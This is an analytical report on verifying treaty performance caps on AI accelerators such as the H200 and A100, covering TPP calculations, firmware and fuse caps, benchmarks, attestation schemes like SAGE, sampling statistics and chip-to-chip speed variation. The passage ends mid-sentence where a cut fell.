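# Verifying AI chip performance limits with benchmarks and firmware attestation

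## What a downgraded AI chip is and what an inspector must show

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200, is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Makers also sell slower versions, mostly because US export rules restrict sales of the full versions to China. A downgraded chip is an accelerator deliberately set to perform below what its silicon could deliver, and its cap is the limit that holds it there. Some proposals for international AI agreements would cap chips that owners already have and send inspectors to check the caps.

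The reason to cap a chip instead of destroying it is mostly cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and moves nearly all accelerators into monitored buildings. Under its Article V, a surplus chip counts as a working chip until inspectors certify its destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, by the draft's estimate, and the research group Epoch AI counts some 20 million frontier accelerators worldwide, so the stock is worth very roughly $600 billion. Much of it also runs AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve. The drawback of keeping chips is the risk of breakout, in which a government drops the agreement and races ahead before others can react. Scher and colleagues think that rebuilding might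 take a decade or more if the world dismantled both its chips and the factories that make them, but they accept a shorter warning time to keep chips in use. A cap lengthens the warning time, but only by as long as it takes to remove the cap.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the measures in eight proposed agreements. Five of the agreements limit bandwidth or latency, while only two limit arithmetic rate or number precision.

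### Four quantities and one formula

Four numbers describe most of what an accelerator can do for AI. The arithmetic rate is how many multiplications and additions the chip completes per second. It depends on the number format; for example, the H200 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Memory capacity is how much data the chip's own memory holds. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between that memory and the processor. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips.

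Which chip specifications limit performance depends on the workload. Large training runs need fast arithmetic and fast interconnect, because thousands of chips must keep sharing their updates. Text generation is often limited by memory instead. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *NVIDIA H200 SXM* that the H200 generates text clearly faster than the H100, although the two have the same arithmetic rate. The H200's memory is 76% larger and 43% faster.

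The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, defines these quantities for export licensing in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Memory bandwidth covers every path between the chip and its memory, inside or outside the package. Interconnect bandwidth covers all other inputs and outputs in both directions, including the bus to the host computer, but excludes traffic to other chips in the same package. Nvidia lists 900 GB/s for the H200's chip-to-chip links and 128 GB/s for the bus, so its interconnect bandwidth under this definition is about 1,028 GB/s. SemiAnalysis lists the same chip-to-chip links at 450 GB/s because it counts only one direction. An inspector who mixes the two conventions will introduce a factor-of-two error before running any test.

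For arithmetic the US government uses a single score, total processing performance or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step contains a multiplication and an addition, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. Datasheet rates already count both operations, so in practice TPP is the datasheet rate times the number of bits in the format. If a chip handles several formats, its TPP is the highest of these products. If it has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

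For the H200, SemiAnalysis gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the rate is 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 = 15,824, the same apart from rounding. At 64 bits Nvidia's best figure is 67 trillion, which yields only 4,288, so the 8-bit result is the one that counts because it is the highest. Nvidia's own sheet lists 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, twice the SemiAnalysis figure, because Nvidia assumes sparse data, in which the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The Bureau counts dense data only. Multiplying Nvidia's 8-bit figure by eight gives 31,664, which wrongly puts the H200 far above the threshold of 21,000 that the Bureau set in 2026. The correct result of 15,832 is well below it.

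The Bureau bases TPP on the theoretical peak performance that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This works for a product on sale, but not for a chip that an agreement has downgraded. The H200's brochure, for example, will give the same figures after a downgrade as before, so the inspector has to find the chip's actual rate some other way.

TPP also doesn't cover memory or links, and chips already on the market show how much that leaves out. The figures below come from Nvidia, SemiAnalysis and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on how to meter the useful output of AI hardware. The TPP column is calculated from the 16-bit rates.

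| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillion/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s, both directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 96 | 3.9 | 900 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 192 | 5.3 | 896 |
| AMD MI308X | 233 | about 3,700 | 192 | 5.3 | 896 |

The MI308X has 17.8% of the MI300X's arithmetic rate but is otherwise unchanged. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate but 20% more memory. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* combines several specifications into one score, giving the H20 0.75 and Huawei's Ascend 910B 0.51. These scores are projected from published specifications rather than measured, and a different weighting would change them. Still, the comparison suggests that the H20 is more than 15% as useful as the H100.

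*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that two earlier export versions, the A800 and H800, used chips basically identical to the unrestricted ones but had slower links, and that the H800 also had reduced 64-bit arithmetic performance. The United States extended its ban to both in October 2023 and restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). An agreement that capped only one quantity would probably also allow chips that meet the cap but remain powerful in other respects.

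### Where a cap can live

A specification sheet gives a chip's performance limit but not how the limit is imposed. AMD could have reached the MI308X's numbers by leaving out compute units, permanently disabling them or limiting them in software, and the sheet would be the same. How the limit is imposed matters more to an inspector than its size, because it determines what the owner must do to restore the lost performance.

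A performance cap is hardest to undo when parts are physically missing from inside the chip package. Software cannot restore a missing memory bank or missing compute units, and the owner would need something close to a chip factory to add them. Inspectors can also slow a cluster by removing the cables and switches between its chips, but the owner can plug in new ones.

A fuse is a bit in the silicon that can be written only once and records a permanent setting, such as that a certain compute unit is off. Chipmakers use fuses routinely, for example to sell chips with a few defective units as cheaper models. How permanent the effect is depends on the design. In some designs the fuse controls the circuit directly, and the unit stays off whatever software runs. In others the chip's firmware reads the bit and turns the unit off, so the limit is only as secure as the firmware. Chipmakers seldom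 publish which design they use.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip and sets its clocks, memory and links. The maker of a modern accelerator signs each firmware version with a secret key, and the chip loads only versions with a valid signature. An owner who can write firmware but can't sign it therefore can't replace the signed version that contains the performance cap. The cap fails if the key leaks, the signature check has a flaw, the chip still accepts an older signed version from before the cap, or the maker signs a faster version.

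A cap set in the driver is easy to undo because the driver is software on the host computer, which the owner controls. Nvidia blocks direct data transfers between the memory of its consumer cards and other devices. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) traces this block to the proprietary driver rather than the hardware, and uses the term "soft locked". Power limits are even weaker caps. The H200's limit is configurable by design, up to 700 watts, so that operators can save electricity.

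An agreement on surplus chips covers chips that left the factory long ago. Nobody can remove compute units from finished silicon, and new fuses can be written in the field only if the chip's maker left that possible. The cap would therefore probably be set in firmware, supplemented by removing some cables and boards. That puts it in the middle of the scale, where the evidence is hardest to interpret. Owners have already restored higher speeds on some capped cryptocurrency-mining cards.

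### Benchmarks and attestation

Inspectors have two tools that don't require opening the chip. One is a functional benchmark, a program that gives the chip a known amount of work and times it. The work is often multiplying two large matrices, because their size determines the number of operations, and dividing that number by the elapsed time gives the rate. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) includes such a test on H100s and H200s, in 64-bit arithmetic, under power limits from 200 to 700 watts. Speed rose steeply between 200 and 400 watts, while each further step above 500 watts added only about 10%. The benchmark could therefore detect the power cap, which the operator could lift with a command.

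Attestation is a signed statement from a device about which firmware and settings it is running. The maker places a secret key in the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, a small protected component computes a fingerprint of the firmware before that firmware runs. The inspector then sends a random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer, and the chip signs the fingerprint and the number with its key and returns them. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the reference measurement, which is the published fingerprint of the approved firmware. The protected component and the key form the root of trust, and if either is compromised, the report is worthless even if the signature scheme is sound.

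A firmware attestation report covers only what the protected component measured, so it may not cover a cap set by a driver on the host computer. The other weak point is the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips that would attest their own location, and warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake the location. Faking a firmware report would also require extracting the key.

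### Three claims that need separate proof

An inspector might want to establish three things that are easily confused: that the chip is slow now, that it cannot run faster in its present state, whatever program or command the owner gives it, and that it will stay slow until the next check.

An H200 with its power limit set to 200 watts would do badly on a matrix benchmark, but one command from the operator could make it run much faster a moment later. A claim that the chip can't run faster in its present state would be false, and the benchmark result would not reveal this. A benchmark shows that the chip can reach at least the measured speed. To rule out a higher speed, the inspector must know where the cap is implemented and which settings the owner can change, which requires attestation, a physical examination or the maker's design documents.

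If the cap is set in signed firmware, attestation confirms that the chip runs the approved version, and that version accepts no command to go faster, then the chip is capped at the time of inspection. But the owner may replace the firmware the day after the inspector leaves. Showing that the chip will stay capped requires a safeguard that lasts between visits, such as a seal, a camera, a fuse or frequent unannounced checks.

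The interval between inspections must be shorter than the time an owner would need to restore downgraded chips and complete a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. If the work could be spread without losses, 1,600 H100s would reach the treaty's ban on 10^24 operations in the same time. An owner who could restore 1,600 chips in a few days would have time between monthly inspections to lift the cap, finish the run and put the cap back. If restoring them took a year of laboratory work, monthly inspections would be often enough. Benchmarks can't measure how long restoration would take.

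All of this applies separately to each capped quantity, because proof that the arithmetic rate is low and will stay low is not evidence about the links.

### Who the inspector is up against

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, take "verify" to mean that nations can detect non-compliance, ideally early and reliably, and they assume that the other side is actively hiding its violations. Scher and Thiergart go further and take well-resourced states as the main threat. That is the right assumption for downgraded chips, but it is demanding because the owner has the chips in its own building, along with the host computers, power supply and cooling. It can also buy identical chips and spend years learning how to lift the cap, ruining as many as it likes.

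An owner who wants to remove the caps must do so on many chips. A method that frees one chip after a month on a laboratory bench is no use to a government that needs 1,600 of them. A method that takes one engineer-day per chip is a more serious threat, since thirty engineers would finish in about eleven working weeks, and a file that any technician can load over the network is more serious still. The owner could also leave the caps in place and use more chips. At 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate, about 10,700 capped chips match 1,600 uncapped ones on paper, so a cap on speed does little without a limit on the number of chips or on the links that let so many work together.

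Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against such an opponent, but say that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for missing technology. Scher and colleagues are also sceptical of checking chips remotely, and point out that an owner could decline to update the chips' firmware.

Even well-engineered attestation requires an inspector to trust the chip's maker. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have the United States and China check each other, but Nvidia and AMD, which sign the firmware and issue the certificates for their chips, are both American companies. A Chinese inspector checking a capped H200 in Texas would be relying on a signature from a company that the US government might order to sign different firmware.

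## What a speed test can prove in theory

Suppose an inspector gives a capped chip a job of 10^15 operations and gets the right answer back after 10 seconds. The chip's top speed is then at least 100 trillion operations per second. In general, a chip that completes W operations in t seconds has a top speed R of at least W/t. A cap means that R is at most some permitted value C. The 10-second run disproves a cap of 80 trillion, but it can't confirm a cap of 120 trillion, because the chip might be able to reach 900 trillion and have run slowly during the test.

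A benchmark can therefore prove a breach but not compliance. A result that exceeds the cap by more than the measurement error is enough to prove a breach, as long as the chip did the work without help from other machines. A result below the cap shows only how fast the chip ran one program, with particular settings, on one day. Repeating the test a thousand times would make the lower bound on the chip's top speed more precise but would still give no upper bound.

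A chip's measured speed can fall far short of its top speed even when nobody is cheating. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, wrote the same function twice for an Nvidia A100 accelerator. The first version was in Nvidia's general-purpose assembly language, and Nvidia's assembler optimised it as far as it could. For the second, they built a tool that generated machine instructions tuned to the A100. The second version ran about 230% faster. An inspector with only the first program would have measured less than half the speed the A100 could reach.

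Security researchers have relied on the same asymmetry since at least 2004. In *Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms*, Jakobsson and Johansson looked for malware on phones by timing a computation. They point out that an attacker can easily make the computation take longer but can't make it appear to take less time than it did, because the verifier measures the time. This helps them detect malware because delay is their sign of infection. With a restored chip, the asymmetry helps the owner, who wants the chip to look slow.

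### How SAGE checks a chip by timing it

Software-based attestation checks a device by timing a computation that tampering would slow down. It needs no secret key inside the device, which makes it attractive when the inspector doesn't trust the chip's maker. Ivanov and colleagues built SAGE for Nvidia's A100, and to their knowledge it was the first system of this kind for a GPU.

In the paper's scenario, a user wants to run a program on a GPU in a machine that an attacker administers. The verifier is a small program on the same machine's Intel processor, inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't alter.

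1. The verifier copies a program called the verification function into the GPU's memory. The function occupies the start of a block of 524,288 bytes, and pseudo-random filler takes up the rest.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic units that make up the chip, and starts a clock. These numbers are the challenge. Because they are new each time, an attacker can't compute the answer in advance.
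3. The GPU computes a checksum, a number that changes if the data changes, over that block of memory. The block includes the function's own instructions. The GPU reads it in an order that depends on the challenge, and mixes each piece into the running total.
4. The GPU combines the totals from all its multiprocessors and returns one result. The verifier does the same calculation for itself, compares the results and looks at the clock.
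5. If the result is right and arrived within the time limit, the verifier concludes that the unmodified function is running. The function then checks the user's program against its expected fingerprint, agrees on a secret key with the verifier and starts the program.

An attacker who has changed the function can still produce the right checksum, but only by doing extra work on each pass to supply the data the verifier expects. This extra work slows the function only if the GPU has no idle capacity, so most of the engineering in SAGE went into keeping the A100 completely busy. The function uses all 65,536 registers in every multiprocessor, so any added code would have to keep its data in slower memory. The function reached 99% of the chip's theoretical peak.

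The time difference between honest and tampered runs is very small. Over 100 runs, the honest function took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds, and expect it to reject an honest GPU about once in 200 runs. They then added one do-nothing instruction to the 428-instruction loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest tampered run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.0002 seconds over the limit.

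The version with these timings lacked one of the defences in Ivanov and colleagues' design. The function is supposed to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, so that an attacker can't run an altered copy from elsewhere in memory. When they added this, the A100 ran at only 75% of its peak, which leaves an attacker a quarter of the chip to work with. Another variant reached 100%, but the verifier then needed 497 seconds on an AMD processor, or 2,337 on an Intel one, to compute the expected answer. They attribute these limits to the lack of public documentation for Nvidia's hardware and think a chipmaker could do better.

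The checksum covers the verification function and a second check covers the user's program, but neither covers the firmware that sets the GPU's clock. The scheme also assumes that the Nvidia driver, which runs on the host computer, is uncompromised and that the attacker does not physically tamper with the chip.

### Earlier schemes and the dispute over them

In 2004, Arvind Seshadri and others published SWATT, a check of this kind for small embedded devices. The device reads its own memory in pseudo-random order, and malicious code has to check whether each read touches memory it has changed. In 2005, *Pioneer*, by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, applied the idea to an Intel server processor and used it to detect malicious changes to the Linux operating system.

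Li, McCune and Perrig (2011) came closer to the inspector's problem in *VIPER* by checking the firmware of a Netgear network card inside a computer. They worried most about a proxy attack, in which the card passes the challenge to a faster machine to answer. They made each challenge so short that passing it on would take longer than answering it. An honest exchange took 2,202 nanoseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Tampering on the card added more than 280 nanoseconds, and by their calculation the fastest possible proxy would add about 325. After passing the timed test, the card computes a fingerprint of its whole memory, including the firmware.

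Other researchers attacked these schemes from the start. In *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) broke a related system called Genuinity, which relied on hardware side effects that should have been slow to imitate. The best-known critique is *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, by Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009). They presented two general ways to get malicious code past such checks, and specific attacks on SWATT and on a second family of schemes called ICE. They ran all of these attacks on commercial sensors and argued that SWATT and ICE would be hard to repair.

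Jakobsson and Johansson note that some of the 2009 findings are contested, and they also criticise SWATT for not dealing with devices that can contact outside helpers. Two years after the critique, Li and colleagues reported that VIPER detects every software-only attack known to them.

Neither side has a proof that a given checksum function is the fastest possible. Seshadri and colleagues called finding such a proof an open problem in 2005, as did Li and colleagues in 2011. Without one, an attacker might find a faster function and use the saved time for tampering. Li and colleagues were also unsure about their own test attacks. The proxy they built took about 43,700 nanoseconds per exchange, while the theoretical minimum for the detour was 1,152. Passing such a test is therefore evidence against the attacks people have tried so far, but not a guarantee.

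### Why the method fails for caps

All of these schemes assume that the verifier knows how fast the device is. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed. Seshadri and colleagues assume that nobody has overclocked the processor (run it above its rated clock speed), and Li and colleagues put overclocking outside their scope. The *AsiaCCS Attestation Tutorial*, a set of conference slides, lists the need for exact knowledge of the hardware first among the approach's limits.

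If an inspector believes a chip is capped, restoring its full speed is equivalent to overclocking it, because the chip runs faster than the inspector expects. None of these schemes was designed for performance caps, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their assumptions.

A 1% error about the clock speed is enough to defeat the check. If an A100's clock ran 1% faster than the verifier assumed, and the run time shrank in proportion, the tampered function, with its extra instruction, would finish in about 0.493 seconds, inside the limit of 0.4964 seconds.

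If a chip is capped at a quarter of full speed, its owner can secretly remove the cap and still pass a speed test. When the test should take the capped chip 1,000 seconds, the restored chip can compute the correct answer in 250 seconds, wait 750 seconds, and return it on time. Allowing four times the honest run time in SAGE would give an attacker room for about 1,284 extra instructions in a loop where the original design could detect one.

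Tightening the time limit doesn't help, because the owner of a restored chip can delay its answer to match a capped chip under any limit. If the inspector demands an answer within 250 seconds, for example, a chip with a genuine cap will miss the deadline, and the owner can make a restored chip miss it too.

The owner may not need to fake anything. If a command can slow the restored chip before the test, it will have the timing, power draw and heat of a slow chip. No measurement of that run, however precise, can show what the chip would have done under a different command.

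The same reasoning applies to memory capacity. Jakobsson and Johansson fill all of a phone's free memory with data that the verifier chooses, so that malicious code can't stay in memory without slowing the phone down. This works because the verifier knows how much memory the phone has. If the phone had 256 megabytes but the verifier believed it had 128, it could hold the test data in one half and the malicious code in the other. An inspector who fills an accelerator's memory likewise learns only the minimum amount it can hold.

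Running the check at full speed, where the owner has no slack, and having the verified program impose the cap afterwards would require a chip that can return to full speed on command. The agreement is meant to remove that ability. The verified program would also have to stay in control of the chip from then on, which SAGE doesn't guarantee. After the user's program finishes, the verifier has to repeat the whole check before relying on the GPU again.

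### Where an upper bound could come from

An upper bound has to rest on something other than the timed run. For memory bandwidth, the hardware itself can supply one. An accelerator's memory sits in stacks beside the processor, and each stack has a fixed number of data pins that carry one bit at a time. The bandwidth in bytes per second therefore can't exceed

stacks × pins per stack × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

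For example, a chip with four memory stacks, each with 1,024 data pins rated for up to 6.4 gigabits per second, has a maximum memory bandwidth of 4 × 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 3,277 gigabytes per second. With only two stacks, the maximum would be about 1,640, and no firmware change could raise it at that data rate. An inspector could count the stacks in an X-ray image and look up the number of pins in the memory standard. The data rate is the least certain of the three numbers, because parts often tolerate somewhat more than their rating. At a 10% higher rate, the two-stack chip would reach about 1,800 gigabytes per second, so an agreement would have to allow for such a margin.

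The same kind of count works less well for arithmetic. The A100's 108 multiprocessors each have 64 units for 32-bit arithmetic. If each unit completes one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the chip can perform at most 108 × 64 × 2 = 13,824 such operations per cycle. At 1.4 gigahertz, that is 19.4 trillion per second. But the chip also has separate units for other number formats and for matrix arithmetic, which the inspector would have to count too.

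A bigger problem with calculating a chip's maximum speed from its parts is that the result is a useful ceiling only if the cap consists of missing parts. If firmware holds an A100 to a quarter of its speed, the chip still has all 108 multiprocessors, so the calculation gives the uncapped speed.

For a firmware cap, the inspector needs a trustworthy reading of the settings, such as how many units are on and the highest clock that the firmware will accept under any command. The multiplication then gives the capped chip's ceiling. For example, if the firmware accepts no clock above 0.35 gigahertz, the A100's 32-bit ceiling falls to 4.8 trillion operations per second. This ceiling is correct only if the reading is true, which has to be established by attestation with a built-in key. A benchmark can also help check the reading. If it measures 7 trillion operations per second, the reported settings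 are false.

### How many chips to test

An inspector who faces tens of thousands of chips will test only some of them. Let f be the fraction of the stock that the owner has secretly restored, and let d be the probability that the test exposes a restored chip when the inspector tests one. A chip picked at random is restored with probability f, and the test then exposes it with probability d, so a single pick catches the owner with probability fd and misses with probability 1 − fd. If the picks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − fd)^n. The chance of at least one catch is

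1 − (1 − fd)^n

With f = 1%, a perfect test and 300 chips, this probability is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. The table shows how quickly it falls as the test gets weaker.

| Restored fraction f | Detection probability d | Chance of a catch with 300 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 1 | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 26% | 2,995 |
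| 1% | 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The last row applies to a benchmark used alone against an owner who can slow the chips down at will. Testing every chip in the country would give the same result as testing one.

Larger stocks of chips require larger samples, because the breakout threat depends on the number of restored chips while the formula depends on their fraction. By the estimates in the first section, 1,600 restored H100s could finish a forbidden training run in about a week. In a stock of 100,000 chips they make up 1.6%, and a perfect test needs 186 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. If the same 1,600 chips are in a stock of a million, it needs 1,871.

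The formula also assumes that the tests fail independently of one another, which is often untrue when the owner is cheating. Suppose the inspector thinks there is an even chance that the owner has found a trick that defeats the test. A trick that works on one chip will probably work on all chips of the same model, so d is equally likely to be 1, which gives a 95% chance of a catch, or 0, which gives no chance. The overall chance is about 48%, compared with the 78% that the table gives for a d of 0.5, and testing more chips cannot raise it above 50%. The inspector would do better to add a different kind of test than to test more chips with the same one.

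The inspector also has to choose the chips from a complete list, because chips missing from it can't be picked. The inspector must then stop the owner from swapping the chosen chips before the test. At SAGE's false-alarm rate of about one in 200, a sample of 300 compliant chips would produce one or two failures, so the inspector needs a rule for repeating tests before accusing anyone.

### What happens between two checks

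Even after a perfect test, an owner could restore the chips to full speed and cap them again before the next visit. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with malicious firmware, which could delete itself when the verifier makes contact and return later if the original weakness is still there. SAGE prevents this for a single program by having the verification function start that program directly, so nothing else can run in between. But an agreement on capped chips has to cover months, not just the start of one program.

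If the owner has enough notice to lower every restored chip that the inspector might pick, the owner can pass every inspection. The notice, measured from when the owner learns of an inspection to when the test begins, therefore has to be shorter than the time needed to lower those chips.

An inspector can't catch a raised power limit in time, because the owner can reset it by command while the inspector is still at the gate. The inspector has better odds when the work is manual. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes to lower a chip's performance again, and the owner has 1,600 restored chips and 20 technicians. Lowering them all would take about 13 hours, so an inspector who starts testing after two hours would find roughly 1,360 chips still restored. The time and cost of real restorations vary widely between products.

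Inspections at short notice can still miss a violation if the owner needs the chips only briefly. Suppose the owner restores them for one week a year, long enough for the training run above, and inspectors visit on 12 random days. The chance that at least one visit falls in that week is 1 − (51/52)^12, or about 21%. Inspectors would need 155 visits a year, about three a week, for a 95% chance.

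## How accurately a chip's speed can be measured

The measurement error an inspector must allow for depends on the quantity being measured. Tests of memory bandwidth on identical accelerators agree to within a fraction of a percent. Arithmetic rates can differ by more than 10% between two chips of the same model, and a poorly chosen test program can understate a chip's speed by half.

### Arithmetic

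The standard test of arithmetic speed is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices produces n² entries, each of which takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the job requires about 2n³ operations. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), Sinha, Guliani and colleagues multiplied matrices with 25,536 rows and columns, which takes 33.3 trillion operations. Some of the Nvidia V100 chips in the Summit supercomputer needed 2.51 seconds, a rate of 13.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

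An inspector has to repeat the test in every number format the chip supports, because a chip may use different circuits for each. The test program also has to be good enough to keep those circuits busy. AMD markets the MI300X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent test in which it reached only about 620 trillion, or 47%, and attributes the shortfall to AMD's immature software. *ShuntServe* (2026), a paper on running language models on mixed hardware, reports that Nvidia's L4, a smaller data-centre chip, reached about 55 trillion operations per second, or about 45% of its official 121 trillion.

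Shortfalls this large can hide a breach even when the owner is honest. If an agreement capped the MI300X at half its peak, or about 654 trillion operations per second, the uncapped chip in the independent test would have passed.

Using the chipmaker's tuned software library reduces the problem. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) prefer such libraries in *ClusterBench*, a system for testing every chip in a computing centre, because portable code reaches only part of a chip's peak speed. The inspector can also run the same program on an uncapped reference chip and compare the results, so there is no need to trust the chipmaker's advertised speed.

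The reference chip has to be exactly the same version as the chip being tested. According to Chips and Cheese, a site that tests processors, Nvidia sells one H100 with 114 multiprocessors enabled and a 350-watt limit, and another with 132 enabled and a limit of up to 700 watts. An inspector who compared a normal 350-watt chip with a 700-watt reference would wrongly conclude that someone had capped it.

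### Memory

Memory tests are based on a benchmark called STREAM, which works through arrays too long to fit in the small, fast memory on the processor. Ujeniya and colleagues use a version that computes a = b + c × d for each position in four long arrays. Each step moves four numbers and does only two arithmetic operations, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. Dividing the bytes moved by the elapsed time gives the bandwidth.

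Good benchmark programs come close to a chip's specified memory bandwidth. *Evaluating the Performance of NVIDIA's A100 Ampere GPU for Sparse Linear Algebra* (2020) ran BabelStream, a version of STREAM for GPUs, with 8.2 GB arrays on the 40 GB A100 and measured 1.33 to 1.4 TB/s, about 90% of the specified 1.5 TB/s. *Apple vs. Oranges* (2025) measured 3.7 TB/s, or 94% of the peak, on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU.

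Measured memory speed also depends on the program used. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) notes that low-level tools such as Nvidia's nvbandwidth often don't reflect the speeds available to ordinary AI software. That is a drawback for someone planning a training run, but a low-level tool is the better choice for an inspector, who wants the highest speed the memory can reach.

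To measure memory capacity, the inspector writes a different pseudo-random value to every address and then reads them all back. All the writing has to come first so that, if the chip secretly sends two addresses to the same physical cell, the second write destroys the first value and the error shows up on reading. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 80 GB of memory at 3.35 TB/s, so one pass over an H100's memory could take as little as 24 milliseconds. Measurement error hardly matters, because an address either returns the right value or doesn't. But the test reaches only the memory that the chip makes available to software, and TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes a mining card sold with 8 GB that physically holds about ten times as much.

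### Links

Link tests use the communication patterns of AI training. In an all-to-all exchange, each chip sends different data to every other chip, which loads all the links at once. In AllReduce, an operation that training repeats constantly, the chips add up their numbers and each receives the total.

Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, timed AllReduce on Nvidia H200s at Meta. Among chips in one server, large messages took almost the same time on every run. Across eight servers, times fluctuated by milliseconds and the slowest runs took up to about ten times as long as the average, possibly because of network congestion. An inspector can therefore measure links inside a server precisely, but needs a quiet network and many repetitions to measure links between servers. The fastest run is the most informative because traffic can only slow transfers.

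Measured speed also depends on the size of the transfer. *Pie* (2024) found that, on the link between the processor and the GPU in the GH200, only transfers larger than 16 MB used 95% of the bandwidth. It gives the link's speed as 419 GB/s towards the GPU and 371 GB/s back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) puts the theoretical limit at 450 GB/s but reports that its own tests fell well short. If that limit applies to each direction separately, *Pie*'s figures are 93% and 82% of it. The two papers' results seem to differ partly because the *Hitchhiker's Guide* tests drove the transfers from the processor's side.

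### Identical chips run at different speeds

Even a perfect program runs at different speeds on two chips of the same model. Sinha and colleagues were among the first to measure this on a large scale. They tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five American computing clusters, the largest being Summit with 27,648 V100s. Excluding outliers, matrix multiplication speed varied by 5% to 9% within a cluster. The worst outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median chip. The speed of training an image-recognition model varied by 22%, while the speed of a graph program limited by memory varied by only 1%.

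Power is the main cause of the speed differences between chips. A V100 lowers its clock when it reaches its 300-watt power limit, and because silicon varies from chip to chip, some reach that limit at a lower clock than others. Sinha and colleagues compared two V100s that ran at the same temperature and drew nearly the same power. One settled at 1,327 megahertz and the other at 1,440, which made an 8% difference in speed. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures between chips but not the range of speeds.

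Later studies cover newer chips and larger fleets:

- Golden and colleagues tested more than 20,000 chips at Meta, from the V100 to the H200. The spread in matrix multiplication was between 1.6% and 14%, depending on the hardware and where it was installed. They also collected the average clocks of 286,212 H100s under full load, which ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz.
- Ujeniya and colleagues tested 384 water-cooled H100s and 304 air-cooled A100s at a German university computing centre. The spread in matrix multiplication was at most about 5%, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Memory bandwidth varied by less than 0.05%, because the memory test doesn't push the chips to their power limit.
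- *GEM* (2026) measured how fast chips served language models. Speeds varied by 15.9% between Nvidia L40s but by only 1.4% between Amazon's Trainium chips.

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each team defined the spread differently and ran different programs. But the teams agree that a spread of several percent in arithmetic speed is normal and that it can exceed 10%.

Heat adds to the speed differences caused by variation in the silicon. In Golden and colleagues' repeated tests, 76% of clock changes came from the chips' software temperature limits. On Ujeniya and colleagues' air-cooled A100s, hotter chips were slower, but on their water-cooled H100s temperature made no difference. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, describe how uneven heat links the speeds of GPUs that run at the same time, so a chip may test differently alone than in a busy server.

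A chip's speed usually varies less from run to run than it differs from that of neighbouring chips. Sinha and colleagues found a median variation between runs of 0.12% on Summit's chips and 0.44% on another cluster's, but 6% on a cluster of AMD chips. Golden and colleagues ran the same multiplications 1,000 times on typical chips and found variations of 1% to 6.5%. Slow chips tend to stay slow, and eight of the ten worst chips in one of Sinha's matrix tests were also outliers in image-model training. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) concludes that an operator needs to profile each GPU only once.

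### When the spread matters

Whether a spread of 5% or 14% is a problem depends on how deep the cap is. Suppose uncapped chips of one model range from 1 − s to 1 + s times the typical speed, and a cap reduces every chip to a fraction k of its own speed. The fastest capped chip then runs at k(1 + s), and the slowest uncapped one at 1 − s. A single pass mark can separate the two groups only if the first number is smaller than the second, which means that

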